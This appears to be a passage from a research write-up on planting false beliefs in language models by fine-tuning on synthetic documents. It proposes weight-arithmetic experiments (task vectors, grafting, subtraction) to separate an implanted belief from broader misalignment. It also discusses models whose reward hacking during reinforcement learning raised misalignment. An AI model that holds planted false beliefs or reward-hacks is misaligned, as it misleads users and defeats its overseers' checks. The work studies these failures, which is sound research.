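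The original model often went along with a claim too, but its answers almost always named the claim's source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared much more often in its middle-layer activations than in those of the trained model, which treated the false claims much like true ones. The trained model still retained more of its ability to distinguish what is real from what is not than models trained on a single claim did.

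In this case the task vector contains a general habit of accepting claims, and the particular claim is in the prompt. Deleting the claim from the prompt should bring back "Canberra" even at α = 1. Lowering α to 0 with the claim still in the prompt might not, because the base model may also answer "Sydney, according to the information provided". Setting α to 0 is guaranteed to restore the old answer only for prompts to which the base model gives that answer.

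### What portability shows and what to subtract

A successful graft shows that the pretrained model and the assistant share enough structure for the same weight change to have similar effects in both. This agrees with the results of emulated fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether the original belief was suppressed or revised, because an override that merely ranked "Sydney" above the original answer could also transfer. The evidence that grafted models believe their claims comes from their answers to varied and adversarial questions.

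Subtracting Δ from the grafted model would only give back the assistant. A more informative experiment would subtract the graft's update from the directly trained model:

θ_post + Δ_direct − λΔ_graft

Both updates come from the same documents, but only Δ_direct comes from training the assistant itself. If the true answer returned while the model still treated the Tyrell Corporation as real, the false belief and the reality drift would be at least partly separate in the weights. If both disappeared together, the same weight changes might be responsible. The graft's update for a different false claim would be a good control, since its documents share the style but not the claim.

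The models from *Knowingly Wrong* allow a subtraction aimed at the surviving belief itself. Each false dataset has a true version written in the same way, so one could calculate

w = (θ_instructed false − θ_instructed true) − (θ_immersive false − θ_immersive true)

The subtractions inside the brackets should remove much of each format's style. Subtracting one bracket from the other should then remove much of what the two false models share, including the habit of giving the false answer. Adding small multiples of w to the immersive model would test whether surviving belief and misalignment can rise while the stated answer stays false. If they did, the experimenter could vary the old belief separately from the assertion, which isn't possible by moving back towards the base. The resulting models would also suit the matched experiment on linked answers if their margins on direct questions were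 equal.

For the models in *Shallow Beliefs*, the final weights are θ0 + τ_documents + τ_hacking. Subtracting τ_documents leaves θ0 plus the update from reinforcement learning, which was learned by a model already trained on the documents. If misalignment then fell to the level of models that had never seen the documents, τ_documents was probably still contributing directly. If misalignment stayed high, the documents had probably changed what the model learned from hacking. The experimenter would need to check that the edited model still hacks, because τ_hacking was learned on top of τ_documents and might have little effect without it.
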